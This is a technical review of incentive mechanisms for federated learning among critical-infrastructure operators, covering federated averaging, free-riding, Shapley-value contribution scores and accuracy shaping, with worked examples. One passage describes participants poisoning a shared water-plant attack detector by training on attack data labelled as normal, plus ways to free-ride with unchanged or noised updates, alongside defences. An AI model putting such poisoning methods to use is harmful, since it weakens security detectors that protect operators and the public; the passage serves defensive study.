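# Incentives for Data Sharing in Federated Learning for Critical Infrastructure

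## Federated learning among infrastructure operators and why participants need a reason to contribute

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a central coordinator, which combines them and returns the updated model. Google engineers introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones. Researchers have since proposed it for electricity grids, waterworks, solar farms and railways, whose operators could learn a good deal from one another's records but have reasons not to exchange them.

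Keeping records on each operator's own systems removes one obstacle to cooperation, but others remain. A power company that joins still pays for computing and staff time, faces some legal risk, and may improve a competitor's forecasts as much as its own. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed incentive mechanisms, which are rules that reward each party for its contribution with money or access to a better model.

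### One round of federated averaging

Most of this work builds on federated averaging, an algorithm that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) presented in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A coordinator, which engineers usually call the server, runs the training. The participants, or clients, hold the data. A participant can be a utility, a railway station, a company or a single device.

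1. The coordinator sends out the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, written $w_t$ in round $t$.
2. Each participant $k$ splits its records into small batches. For each batch $b$ it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$ the size of the step. It may go through all its records several times.
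3. The participant uploads its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. The records stay where they are.
4. The coordinator averages the uploads, giving each participant a weight equal to its share of all the records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records at participant $k$ and $n$ is the total over all $K$ participants. Suppose three utilities hold 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 meter readings, and their local training sets one parameter to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, respectively. The new shared value is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.02. The coordinator does the same for every other parameter and starts the next round.

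Doing more work locally reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that sends one gradient step at a time. They also showed the benefit of pooling in a small experiment, training two models from the same starting parameters on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits. Averaging the two gave a model with clearly lower error on the full training set than either one alone. When the two started from different parameters, averaging gave a bad model, which is why all participants start each round from the same parameters.

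The coordinator never sees the records, so it must rely on each participant to report its number of records, $n_k$, accurately. The formula also gives ten thousand faulty readings the same weight as ten thousand good ones. McMahan and colleagues put participants that never respond or that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their study, and every participant in their experiments followed the algorithm.

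### A few organisations or many devices

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo learning, the participants are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. They are almost always online, the coordinator can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. In cross-device learning, the participants are phones or sensors, up to ten billion in principle. The coordinator might select between 50 and 5,000 devices for a round, with at least 5% expected to drop out. Each device will probably take part no more than once in training a given model.

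The difference matters for rewards because a coordinator that works with five utilities can sign a contract with each, watch its conduct over many rounds and take it to court. None of that is practical with a million household meters, so the reward has to motivate participants the coordinator doesn't know. Some infrastructure projects could use either arrangement. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) gives two workable designs for electricity data, one with 5 utilities as participants and one with 100 groups of meters inside a single utility, and rates trust as higher among utilities than among devices or customers.

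Research on federated learning has focused more on devices than on organisations. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, found that work on rewards had neglected organisations. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, still described most studies of federated learning in general as cross-device. Infrastructure operators are organisations, so a good part of the theory they might draw on was developed with phones in mind.

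### What counts as critical infrastructure, and what its data are like

United States law has defined critical infrastructure since 2001 as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition is still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and federal agencies apply it across 16 sectors. The European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for providing an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. A regional water works easily fits the European definition, but deciding whether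 it fits the American one requires judging how severe the effects of its loss would be.

Infrastructure data has far fewer owners than phone data. A region may have one grid operator and a handful of water companies, so a coordinator that loses one participant may be unable to replace it.

The events that matter most are also rare. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a single water plant as having a narrow range of operating conditions, few recorded incidents and almost no sensor data with labelled attacks. A detector trained at one plant works poorly at others. These limits are the best argument for pooling data, and they also make contributions very uneven in value, since one operator's record of a single unusual fault may be worth more than another's year of normal operation.

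Many infrastructure records are sensitive for security reasons. The US energy regulator, FERC, restricts access to what it calls critical energy/electric infrastructure information, which covers engineering, vulnerability and design details that could help someone plan an attack. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) reports that European privacy law and the North American grid security standards, known as NERC CIP, prevent power companies from freely exchanging customer and infrastructure data, which keeps data stores separate and makes models weaker. European operators must also notify the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and the authorities can inspect and audit them. A company under such oversight will consider what a shared model might reveal to its regulator as well as to its rivals.

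### What a participant gives up

The most obvious cost to participants is computing, which takes processor time, electricity and network capacity. They first have to collect and clean their data and agree on a common format, down to whether a field is called "address" or "location".

Contributing also puts privacy at risk, because an update can reveal information about the records used to produce it. McMahan and colleagues note that in certain text models, the nonzero entries of an update show exactly which words a user typed. For infrastructure operators, such leaks could also create legal risk. The Congressional Research Service observes that private companies own much of US critical infrastructure, and that government programmes depend on their willingness to report incidents even when a report could bring reputational, legal or regulatory consequences. A company's lawyers would therefore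 worry about sharing updates trained on data that contain traces of an unreported breach.

Competitive risk is easiest to see among solar producers. Niakh (2026), in *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices*, studies insurance that pays out when a weather index passes a threshold, without anyone assessing the actual damage. The insurer needs the producers' loss records to fit the index well. Those records reveal a producer's contracts, its hedging and its exposure to penalties for missing a forecast, and Niakh expects producers to withhold or misreport them if the only option is to hand them over. In his tests on German solar farms, the measure of misfit fell from 2.23 with 50 farms to 1.74 with 121, but the larger pool also contained different farms, so its size may not explain the whole drop. The farms were data sets in an experiment, so the tests don't show whether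 producers would choose to join. Niakh also proves that plain federated averaging pulls the index towards farms with stable local weather. This bears on who would want to join, because those farms need the insurance least.

Three problems follow from these costs.

Free-riding means taking the shared model while contributing little or nothing to it. Suppose two utilities each lose 3 units of value by contributing, and each contribution improves the shared model by an amount worth 2 units to each utility. If both contribute, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it ends up with −1 and the other with 2. Each utility is better off by 1 if it holds back, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and both get 0. Theorists have proved that giving everyone the same model also leads to free-riding in more realistic settings. In infrastructure, too, the benefits of one operator's contribution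 spread to the others. *RESILAGENT* (2026), a proposal for European grid operators, promises that an attack pattern seen by one operator will strengthen the detectors of all the others. This helps the group but gives any one operator little reason to contribute.

Free-riding can be hard to spot. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, list some methods: a participant can return the model unchanged, return it with a little noise added, or subtract one round's model from the next and submit the difference as its own update. Training usually still converges, but the final model is worse.

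The next problem is that each participant knows things about its own costs or data quality that the coordinator does not. This private information is called the participant's hidden type. If the coordinator offers everyone the same fee, participants with cheap, poor data accept it, and those with expensive, good data may stay away. Economists call this adverse selection.

Hidden effort, or moral hazard, arises after the parties have agreed. For example, a utility may promise to clean its sensor logs and train on all of them, then skip the cleaning and train on only a tenth of the logs. The coordinator can't detect this from the size and shape of the utility's update, which are the same either way.

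Federated learning networks may not need special mechanisms to get participants to contribute. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. All of them said their projects run on legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. The contracts cover the training procedure, the expected data, access to the model and penalties for violations. Networks deal with free-riding by admitting organisations of similar size, asking for roughly equal contributions and giving everyone the same model. The interviewees came mostly from healthcare and finance, and none of the data-owning organisations was a utility, so the finding may not fully apply to infrastructure operators. It does suggest a drawback, which is that requiring equal contributions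 keeps out small operators, including any that have recorded a rare fault.

### Strategic and malicious participants

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya distinguish obedient users, who follow the protocol regardless of their own benefit, from rational ones, who depart from it when doing so benefits them. They consider obedience unrealistic in practice. A rational user is a strategic participant that chooses what to contribute or report to maximise its own payoff. It may lie about its costs or send a lazy update, and changing the reward can change its behaviour.

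A malicious participant tries to damage the model regardless of what the coordinator pays it. Nijsse and colleagues simulate this threat among water plants. In their main experiments, an attacker controls three of ten plants and trains on sensor data from an attack, labelled as normal operation, so that the shared detector learns to ignore that attack. The usual defence, discarding updates that look unlike the rest, works badly here because honest plants already differ in equipment and daily rhythm, which makes bad updates harder to spot. Four of the seven methods they tested for combining updates accepted between 73% and 100% of the updates trained on physically impossible data.

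One remedy is to test the training data against physics before accepting an update. For example, the level in a tank can change only by what flows in minus what flows out, and invented readings tend to break that relation. Against an attacker who knew the test and adjusted the data to pass it, the check still removed 78% of the damage to the detector's ability to recognise the targeted attack (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). However, a plant could submit honest data for inspection and train on different data. The attackers in the experiment followed a script, and no payment was involved.

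No payment would have changed what those three plants did. Payment might even help a malicious participant if the scheme admits anyone who meets the terms. Making updates traceable may deter such participants slightly better. *RESILAGENT* includes a digital signature on every update so that operators can trace and revoke a bad one, but a test of the system's resistance to poisoning is still planned for the pilot phase. A participant trying to save effort and one trying to stop the detector from working can submit the same false data, so a study that shows resistance to one kind of participant has not shown resistance to the other.

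### The vocabulary of incentive design

Game theory deals with situations in which the best choice for each party depends on the choices of the others. Zeng and colleagues write the payoff of participant $i$ as

$$\pi_i = p_i - c_i(q_i, \theta_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the payment, $q_i$ the contribution, $\theta_i$ the type and $c_i$ the cost. The coordinator's payoff is the value of all the contributions to it, minus the payments. "Payment" is broad here and can include reputation or a copy of the trained model, which for a utility is often the point of joining.

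A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. The two utilities are in one when both hold back. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* that some games have several equilibria or none. In those games, the theory gives no firm prediction.

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one party moves first and the others respond. The coordinator typically moves first by announcing a price for data, which it chooses by predicting how participants will respond. For example, if supplying $q$ units of data costs a participant $cq^2/2$, the participant will supply $q = r/c$ units at a price of $r$ per unit.

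In a reverse auction, the buyer announces what it wants, sellers bid the price at which they would supply it, and the lowest bids win. In federated learning, the coordinator is the buyer and the participants bid to supply model updates.

A contract menu is a list of offers, each pairing a contribution with a reward, say €100 for 1,000 checked readings or €20 for 300 unchecked ones. Each participant picks the offer that suits it, and if the menu is well designed, the choice reveals the participant's type. The coordinator has to pay participants with good data or low costs somewhat more than their costs, an extra called the information rent, or they would take an offer meant for others.

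Designers usually want an incentive scheme to satisfy individual rationality and incentive compatibility. Individual rationality means that taking part leaves a participant no worse off than staying out. Papers often write this as $\pi_i \ge 0$, which assumes that staying out is worth nothing, but a large utility that can train a decent model alone will require a higher payoff to join. Incentive compatibility means that a participant does best by reporting truthfully, or by choosing the offer meant for its type.

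The proofs of both conditions hold for the cost functions the designer assumed. Whether a grid operator's management would see its costs the same way is an empirical question. One researcher interviewed by Kuo and colleagues thought that how an offer looks to the real user matters more than the algorithm behind it. Zeng and colleagues also require the mechanism to improve the model. A few participants with good data can improve accuracy more than many with poor data, so a scheme may meet every economic condition, attract many participants and still fail to improve the model.

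### Measuring who contributed what

To pay for contributions, a coordinator needs a contribution score: a number that estimates how much one participant's data improved the shared model. Counting records is the easy way, and it rewards bulk. The score that researchers discuss most is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It averages what a participant adds over every order in which the group could have formed:

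$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full group, $S$ runs over all groups that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the value of a model that group $S$ trains, with $v = 0$ for the empty group. The bracket is the gain when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

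Suppose there are three utilities, A, B and C. A and B might be neighbouring cities with similar demand, and C a small mountain utility whose records contain ice storms. Let $v$ be the gain in accuracy over an untrained baseline, in percentage points. Alone, A and B each reach 10 and C reaches 4. A and B together reach 12, and either of them with C reaches 16. All three together reach 18. Each row below shows one order of joining and how much each utility adds to $v$ when it joins.

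| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.33 | 6.33 | 5.33 |

The three values add up to 18, the whole gain, and C comes last.

A score that takes less computation is the loss in the full group's value when one participant is removed. Without A the value falls from 18 to 16, and the same happens without B, so each scores 2. Without C it falls to 12, so C scores 6. If the coordinator divides €90,000 in proportion to these scores, C receives €54,000 and A and B receive €18,000 each, compared with about €26,700 for C and €31,700 each for A and B under the Shapley value.

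Both calculations are correct. Under removal, A and B look nearly redundant because each can replace the other, though losing both would leave the group with only 4 of its 18 points. The removal values also add up to only 10 of the 18 points. The Shapley value gives A and B credit for the orders in which one joins before the other, which obscures how much the finished model depends on C. A coordinator has good reason to use the Shapley value to divide a gain already made, but should use removal to find out which utility's departure would do the most harm next year, at least if only one is likely to leave.

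The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. It requires training a model for each possible group of participants, which means 7 models for three participants and more than a million for 20. Zeng and colleagues describe shortcuts that sample some of the orders, or that rebuild the missing models from stored updates without training them again. Any score also depends on the test data used to calculate $v$. If the test set contains hardly any ice storms, C's records will seem to add almost nothing. Participants may also try to inflate their scores. Kuo and colleagues heard of only one project that had estimated contributions in a real setting, and academic researchers did that work on a system separate from the participants' network.

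## Rewarding data with a more accurate model

A coordinator can reward utilities without paying them by promising a more accurate model to those that contribute more data. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) calls this accuracy shaping. In theory, it gets a group to contribute far more data than giving everyone the same model does, but it relies on assumptions that would often not hold for infrastructure operators.

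### Why giving everyone the full model fails

Each participant chooses how many data points $m$ to collect. Its payoff is

$$u(m) = a(m) - cm$$

where $a(m)$ is the accuracy of the model it ends up with, between 0 and 1, and $c$ is its cost per data point in the same units. Once there is enough data for the model to be of any use, accuracy rises with more data, but by less and less. Every data point is worth the same, whoever collects it.

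A participant working alone collects data until the accuracy gained from one more data point is worth only as much as the point costs to collect. This amount of data, $m^*$, is larger for participants with lower costs.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if the coordinator pools all the data and gives everyone the resulting model, only the participant with the lowest collection cost will still collect data, and it will collect just as much as it would have alone. Once its data are in the pool, the accuracy gained from another data point would be worth less to any of the others than the cost of collecting it. The others therefore contribute nothing, and the pool is no larger than that participant's own data set. If several participants tie for the lowest cost, the total stays the same, but the theorem does not determine which of them collects the data.

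The paper's running example is a law that forces makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. The makers would respond by driving less, and each would end up with about as much data as before. Forced sharing also doesn't help with problems too expensive for any one participant, although these are a main reason to pool data. If nobody would collect data for such a problem alone, nobody will collect any for the pool either.

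### The three-part accuracy curve

Under accuracy shaping, the coordinator announces in advance how the accuracy of each participant's copy will depend on its contribution. Participant $i$, which contributes $m_i$, receives a model with accuracy

$$
\begin{cases}
a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\
a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\
a\left(\sum_j m_j\right) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max}
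\end{cases}
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small positive number.

For data contributions up to $m_i^*$, the participant gets a model no better than one it could have trained itself. It would collect this much data anyway, and extra accuracy at this stage would only let it collect less.

A participant working alone would stop at $m_i^*$ data points, because the next one would cost more than it adds in accuracy. Beyond $m_i^*$, the coordinator uses accuracy gained from the other participants' data to improve the participant's copy of the model. The copy's accuracy rises linearly, by slightly more than $c_i$ for each extra data point, so contributing another one always brings a small net gain.

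The line ends at $m_i^{\max}$, where it reaches the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data, the best model the coordinator can provide. The coordinator can make weaker copies by training on part of the pooled data or adding noise to the finished model.

If the coordinator knows every participant's cost, all participants contribute $m_i^{\max}$ in equilibrium and receive the full model, so the coordinator never has to carry out its threat to give out weaker copies. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no scheme can collect more data if it rewards participants only with models and leaves each participant at least as well off as they would be alone.

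### An example with ten utilities

The paper uses a simple accuracy curve for hand calculation, $a(m) = a_{\text{opt}} - 2\sqrt{k/m}$, or zero where this is negative. The ceiling $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best accuracy any amount of data could give, and $k$ measures how hard the task is. The curve comes from a theoretical guarantee about accuracy, so a real detector could be more accurate at every dataset size.

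In an example with ten utilities, $a_{\text{opt}} = 0.95$, $k = 10$ and the cost per reading is $c = 0.00001$, so 1,000 readings cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth.

A utility alone stops where the slope of the curve equals its cost:

$$\sqrt{k}\,m^{-3/2} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^* = k^{1/3}c^{-2/3} \approx 4{,}640$$

Its accuracy is about 0.857, and subtracting the data cost of 0.046 leaves a payoff of 0.811. If the ten utilities share unconditionally, they collect the same total of 4,640 data points, so accuracy stays at 0.857.

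With accuracy shaping, each utility's contribution $m$ is the point where the straight line meets the accuracy of the pooled model:

$$0.95 - 2\sqrt{\frac{10}{10m}} = 0.857 + 0.00001\,(m - 4{,}640)$$

In the solution, each utility contributes about 12,100 data points, or 121,000 in all, and accuracy rises to about 0.932. Adding more utilities would not raise individual contributions much further, because each would contribute at most $3m^*$, or about 13,900, however many took part.

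The table adds a case the paper does not work out, in which the ten utilities choose contributions that maximise their combined payoff. Each data point then benefits all ten utilities, so they collect data until ten times the slope equals the cost.

| Arrangement | Data points per utility | Data points in the pool | Accuracy | Payoff per utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each utility trains alone | 4,640 | no pool | 0.857 | 0.811 |
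| Everyone gets the full model | 464 on average | 4,640 | 0.857 | 0.853 on average |
| Accuracy shaping | 12,100 | 121,000 | 0.932 | 0.811 |
| Highest combined payoff | 2,150 | 21,500 | 0.907 | 0.885 |

The same formulas show when a task is worth attempting alone. At $m^*$ the cost of the data is $(kc)^{1/3}$, and accuracy falls short of its ceiling by twice that amount. The payoff is therefore $a_{\text{opt}} - 3(kc)^{1/3}$, which is at least zero only if

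$$c \le \frac{a_{\text{opt}}^3}{27k}$$

In the example, the cost limit is about 0.0032. The paper gives a limit of $a_{\text{opt}}^3/(3k)$, or about 0.029, which is about nine times as high and does not follow from its own payoff formula. At a cost of 0.01, which is below the paper's limit, a utility that collected data would get a payoff of at most −0.44, so it would collect none.

Accuracy shaping can make such tasks worthwhile. For $n$ participants with equal costs, the cost limit rises to $n$ times the limit for one participant. Suppose the cost is 0.005, too high for any of the ten utilities alone. If all ten participate, each can contribute about 158 data points and obtain a model with an accuracy of 0.79. In a second equilibrium, nobody contributes because a utility gains nothing by starting alone. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the coordinator could rule this out by committing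 to supply some data itself.

They also simulated larger groups, typically with 10,000 participants, in which no participant would have collected any data alone. Total data grew in proportion to the number of participants. The simulations calculate what participants would do if they had the assumed payoffs and always acted on them.

### Who receives the surplus

In the example, a utility under accuracy shaping gets a much better model but ends with the same payoff as if it had stayed out, and this is true of the mechanism in general. Along the straight line, each data point raises accuracy by $c + \varepsilon$ and costs $c$, so the participant gains only $\varepsilon$ per point, and the coordinator sets $\varepsilon$ as close to zero as it can. The whole gain from cooperation goes into collecting more data. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the people who use the model's output, such as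 passengers in safer cars, end up with the benefit.

A participant that collects data more cheaply has to contribute more before it gets any help, and its accuracy then rises more slowly. Even so, halving its cost in the example would raise a utility's payoff from 0.811 to 0.839, just as it would if the utility worked alone, so the utility still has a reason to find cheaper ways of collecting data.

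Utilities writing their own rules would be unlikely to choose accuracy shaping, because on average they do better under unconditional sharing, even with free-riding. They would do better still by agreeing to contribute 2,150 data points each and giving everyone the full model. Such an agreement resembles the contracts that Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described. Accuracy shaping suits a regulator or public agency that wants the most accurate model and can set the terms. The theory assumes that participants have no power to renegotiate, which is a strong assumption where a region has only a handful of utilities.

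Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, find a similar excess when the reward is money. They study payments that align each participant's benefit with its Shapley value. Because this value is an average that includes small groups, where data are scarce and each data point matters more, the payments reward participants for more data than the full group needs. In calculations with three identical participants, these payments always produced more data and a lower combined payoff than a rule designed to maximise that payoff.

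Any cost that the formula omits, such as a legal review, will also keep out a participant with nothing to gain from joining. The mechanism can compensate participants for a fixed cost of joining, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, but the coordinator would need to know the size of that cost.

### What the coordinator has to know

The coordinator needs to know each participant's cost to draw the curve. Small errors matter because participants gain so little from each extra data point. Suppose the coordinator in the example sets the slope at 0.00001, but the true cost is 10% higher. Every data point past $m^*$ then loses money, so each utility collects only what it would alone, about 4,360 data points. If the coordinator overestimates the cost by 10%, each utility contributes about 11,400, only 6% less than with the correct figure, so a coordinator who is unsure of the cost should estimate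 high.

The coordinator also needs the accuracy curve before training starts. Past models might give a fair estimate of it for demand forecasting, but there may be almost no labelled attacks from which to estimate it for an attack detector.

The number of data points is even harder to check. In the 2022 model, participants send their data to the coordinator, which can at least count the data points. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that they set privacy aside and that a working system would need a way to detect fake data. In federated learning, the coordinator sees only the number each participant reports. A utility in the example that reported 12,100 readings but collected none would still receive a model with an accuracy of 0.931. With no collection costs, its payoff would also be 0.931, compared with 0.811 for an honest utility.

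*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) adapts accuracy shaping to federated learning, where data stay with the participants. Its mechanism, RealFM, also allows participants' data to differ and pays them money for each data point beyond $m^*$. Participants must tell the coordinator their costs, how much they value accuracy and how much data they use. RealFM does not check these reports.

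RealFM's algorithm, as written, has another gap. The coordinator sends the current shared model to every device in every round and weakens only the copy it returns at the end, by adding noise or training it further on a skewed part of the data. A device could keep the model from the last round, which would be nearly as good as the final unweakened model.

RealFM also changes the payoff. Bornstein and colleagues argue that going from 98% to 99% accuracy is worth more than going from 48% to 49%, and suggest valuing accuracy $a$ at $1/(1-a)^2 - 1$. On that scale, the first improvement is worth 7,500 and the second about 0.15. In simulations with 16 devices and standard image datasets, RealFM produced up to 10,000 times more data than an adapted version of the 2022 mechanism. Much of this difference probably comes from the new payoff, which gives devices far more reason to collect data. Because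 the devices were simulated, the result does not show how a real owner would value the last percentage point.

A coordinator can avoid relying on reported data sizes by testing the models that participants upload. *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Kong, Li and Zhou, 2022) proposes a scheme in which the coordinator ranks the uploaded models on its own test data, then gives each participant an average of that participant's model and all those ranked below it. The best contributor gets a model that draws on everyone's data, while the worst gets back only its own model. The coordinator repeats this in every round, so a weak contributor never holds the full model.

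Kong and colleagues prove that participants contribute at least as much data as in ordinary federated learning if a model's quality depends only on the amount of training data and the coordinator's test data represent the whole group. Test data with few rare events would distort the ranking of participants, just as they distort contribution scores. A utility ranked last for this reason would get nothing from the other participants. Participants also start each round from different models, and McMahan and colleagues found that averaging models can fail when their starting points differ.

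### When participants' data differ

The 2022 theory treats data points as interchangeable. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), Procaccia, Shao and Shapira tested this assumption on images of handwriting from two sources. They kept the number of training images fixed and varied the share from each source, repeating the training 100 times. The more images came from the first source, the better the model did on that source. Likewise, a utility should expect 1,000 of its own readings to improve a model's accuracy for it more than 1,000 readings from a distant utility would, at least for conditions it sees often.

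Another utility's data can still be very valuable when they cover events that the recipient rarely sees. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with two participants and two kinds of event. Suppose that 98% of a coastal utility's events are floods and 2% are ice storms, and that a mountain utility has the opposite mix. Each wants to be 95% sure that the model's training data include both kinds. They meet that target if each contributes one record. If the mountain utility contributes nothing, the coastal utility needs 149 records to be equally sure of including an ice storm. That outcome is also an equilibrium, because neither utility can contribute less on its own and still meet the target.

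This example also has an equilibrium with low total contributions, and the two utilities might find it. In general, a stable set of contributions may not exist unless participants choose at random. Procaccia and colleagues also construct cases in which even the equilibrium with the lowest total contributions requires far more than full cooperation, and the ratio grows without limit as the required accuracy rises. A single reward curve based on the number of data points would not help here, since it would give the same reward for the hundredth flood as for the first ice storm.

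Their remedy is a central planner that collects a statistical description of each participant's data, calculates a low-cost set of contributions and assigns each participant its share. A participant might misdescribe its data to get a smaller share, so the planner reimburses the exact cost of each contribution, plus or minus a fixed sum, which removes any benefit from a smaller share. For two participants, this is the only rule in a broad class of payment rules that makes truthful reporting each participant's best choice. It generally needs money from outside the group, which accuracy shaping was meant to avoid, although other designs reward truthful reports with access to other participants' data. The planner must also know the costs and be able to enforce the contributions it assigns.

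Participants whose data differ can also regret joining. Alkarmi and colleagues give each pair of participants a weight for how useful one's data are to the other. They find that Shapley-based payments can leave a participant worse off than training alone, even though its data help the others. The rule that maximises the combined payoff avoids this as long as nobody's data harm anyone else, but its guarantee requires each participant's data to benefit at least three participants, including itself, so it would not cover just two neighbouring utilities.

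If a participant's data harm the group overall, the same rule charges that participant until it would rather leave. The harm may be unintended, for example when a utility adds noise to its updates to protect its customers. In the numerical tests, all participants stayed regardless of how they fared, and the researchers calculated separately who would have done better by leaving.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates participants who can drop out during training. Each participant compares the shared model with its own on data it has held back, and sends an update only if the shared model is better. Ordinary federated averaging collapsed under this rule because the first shared model suited few participants, so few sent updates, and the next model was worse. In one test on photographs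 in ten categories, participation averaged 11% and final accuracy was 17%, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the FedUCA method, each participant reports the lowest accuracy it would accept and how its accuracy depends on the weight its update gets in the average. The coordinator then chooses weights that keep as many participants as possible above their minimum. Participation in the same test rose to 53% and accuracy to 67%. Ordinary averaging reached 48% when the researchers forced everyone to take part for the first five rounds, so much of the difference came from avoiding a bad start.

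The participants in these tests followed a fixed rule, reported truthfully and had no costs. FedUCA therefore addresses whether participants stay, but not how much data they would choose to collect. It might still be useful to a grid operator whose readings differ from everyone else's, since the operator could ask for a model that works on its own network.

### When an extra member makes the model worse

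Accuracy shaping also relies on the pooled model getting better, or at least no worse, with every contribution. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, show that a new participant can raise the model's error. They study linear models, and for $K$ participants with $D$ records each, their formula for the error reduces to

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{d\gamma^2}{D} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma^2$$

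Here $d$ is the number of variables in the model, $\gamma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the records, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the participants differ from one another. The first fraction, $d\gamma^2/D$, is the error of a participant training alone. As the group grows, the error moves from this value towards $\sigma^2$.

Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.05. Ten utilities with few records, each with an error of 0.2 alone, would reduce their error to 0.065 by training together. Ten utilities with many records, each with an error of 0.02 alone, would raise theirs to 0.047. The utilities with the most data therefore have the least reason to join, and the full model, the top reward under accuracy shaping, would be worse than their own models.

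More surprisingly, Li and colleagues find that extra members can make the model worse even when everyone's data come from the same source. They trained models on 20 Raspberry Pi computers, using images of handwritten digits. When five devices held 300 images each, adding devices with only 50 images each first increased the error and then reduced it. By their formula, the error would fall below its starting level only after more than 20 of the small devices had joined.

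This second effect appears to depend on how the coordinator averages the updates. The formula weights every participant equally, so a device with 50 images affects the model as much as one with 300. If the coordinator weighted updates by the number of records, as in federated averaging, then by the same reasoning every extra record would reduce the error. However, this requires participants to report their record counts honestly, and it doesn't help with participants whose data really are different.

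Li and colleagues propose selling the model to parties that don't help train it. Each party can train, buy or do without, and the buyers' money pays those who train. The rewards are set so that training and buying give a party the same payoff. In effect, a party that trains pays the same price as a buyer and gets its training costs back. When participants differ a lot, the group does best if only those with many records train, and sometimes only some of those, while the rest buy.

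In the experiments, letting devices that did not train the model buy it raised the combined payoff by up to 352% over the best possible result when only those that train receive it. Part of that gain arises because the total now includes buyers' payoffs. The devices trained real models, but a formula set how much the model was worth to each device, and no owner chose whether to train or buy.

### A weakened detector on a shared grid

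In the payoff $a(m) - cm$, a model's accuracy benefits only the participant that receives it. That may be reasonable for a utility's own demand forecasts. It is less so for a model that detects attacks on a power grid, because an unnoticed intruder at one utility could disconnect lines or falsify readings, and the disturbance could spread to others on the same grid. This danger is an inference from how grids work, and the 2022 paper does not discuss it.

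If one of the ten utilities stops at 8,000 readings while the others contribute 12,100, accuracy shaping gives it a detector with an accuracy of about 0.891, although the coordinator could provide one with 0.932. The weaker detector makes about 60% more errors, and the neighbouring utilities bear part of the risk.

This also weakens the threat the mechanism relies on. Once training is over, the other nine utilities would be safer if the coordinator gave everyone the full detector. A utility that expects them to insist on this can contribute little data and wait for the full detector. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the coordinator always does what it announced, but a regulator responsible for the security of the whole grid might not allow it to.

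When the coordinator knows participants' costs and everyone responds as predicted, no utility ends up with a weak detector. When costs are hidden, the coordinator has to give high-cost participants a less accurate model even if everyone responds as predicted, so that low-cost participants will not pose as high-cost ones. It may also have to leave low-cost participants an information rent. On a grid, the weak detectors could go to small utilities that find data expensive to collect and have few specialists to notice an attack by other means.

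A coordinator could avoid this by giving every utility the full attack detector and tying the accuracy of a less critical model, such as a forecast of demand or equipment wear, to each utility's contribution. That model would then have to be valuable enough to justify contributing security data. Selling the detector to utilities that don't contribute would also keep every copy fully accurate, provided that small utilities could afford it.

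## Auctions that buy data and computing from edge devices

The owner of a home gateway or a roadside sensor often has no use for a better model, so receiving one is no reward. A coordinator that wants the device's data and computing time therefore has to pay for them, usually without knowing what they cost the owner. Reverse auctions, in which the owners compete on price, are the most common type of auction in federated learning, according to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya.

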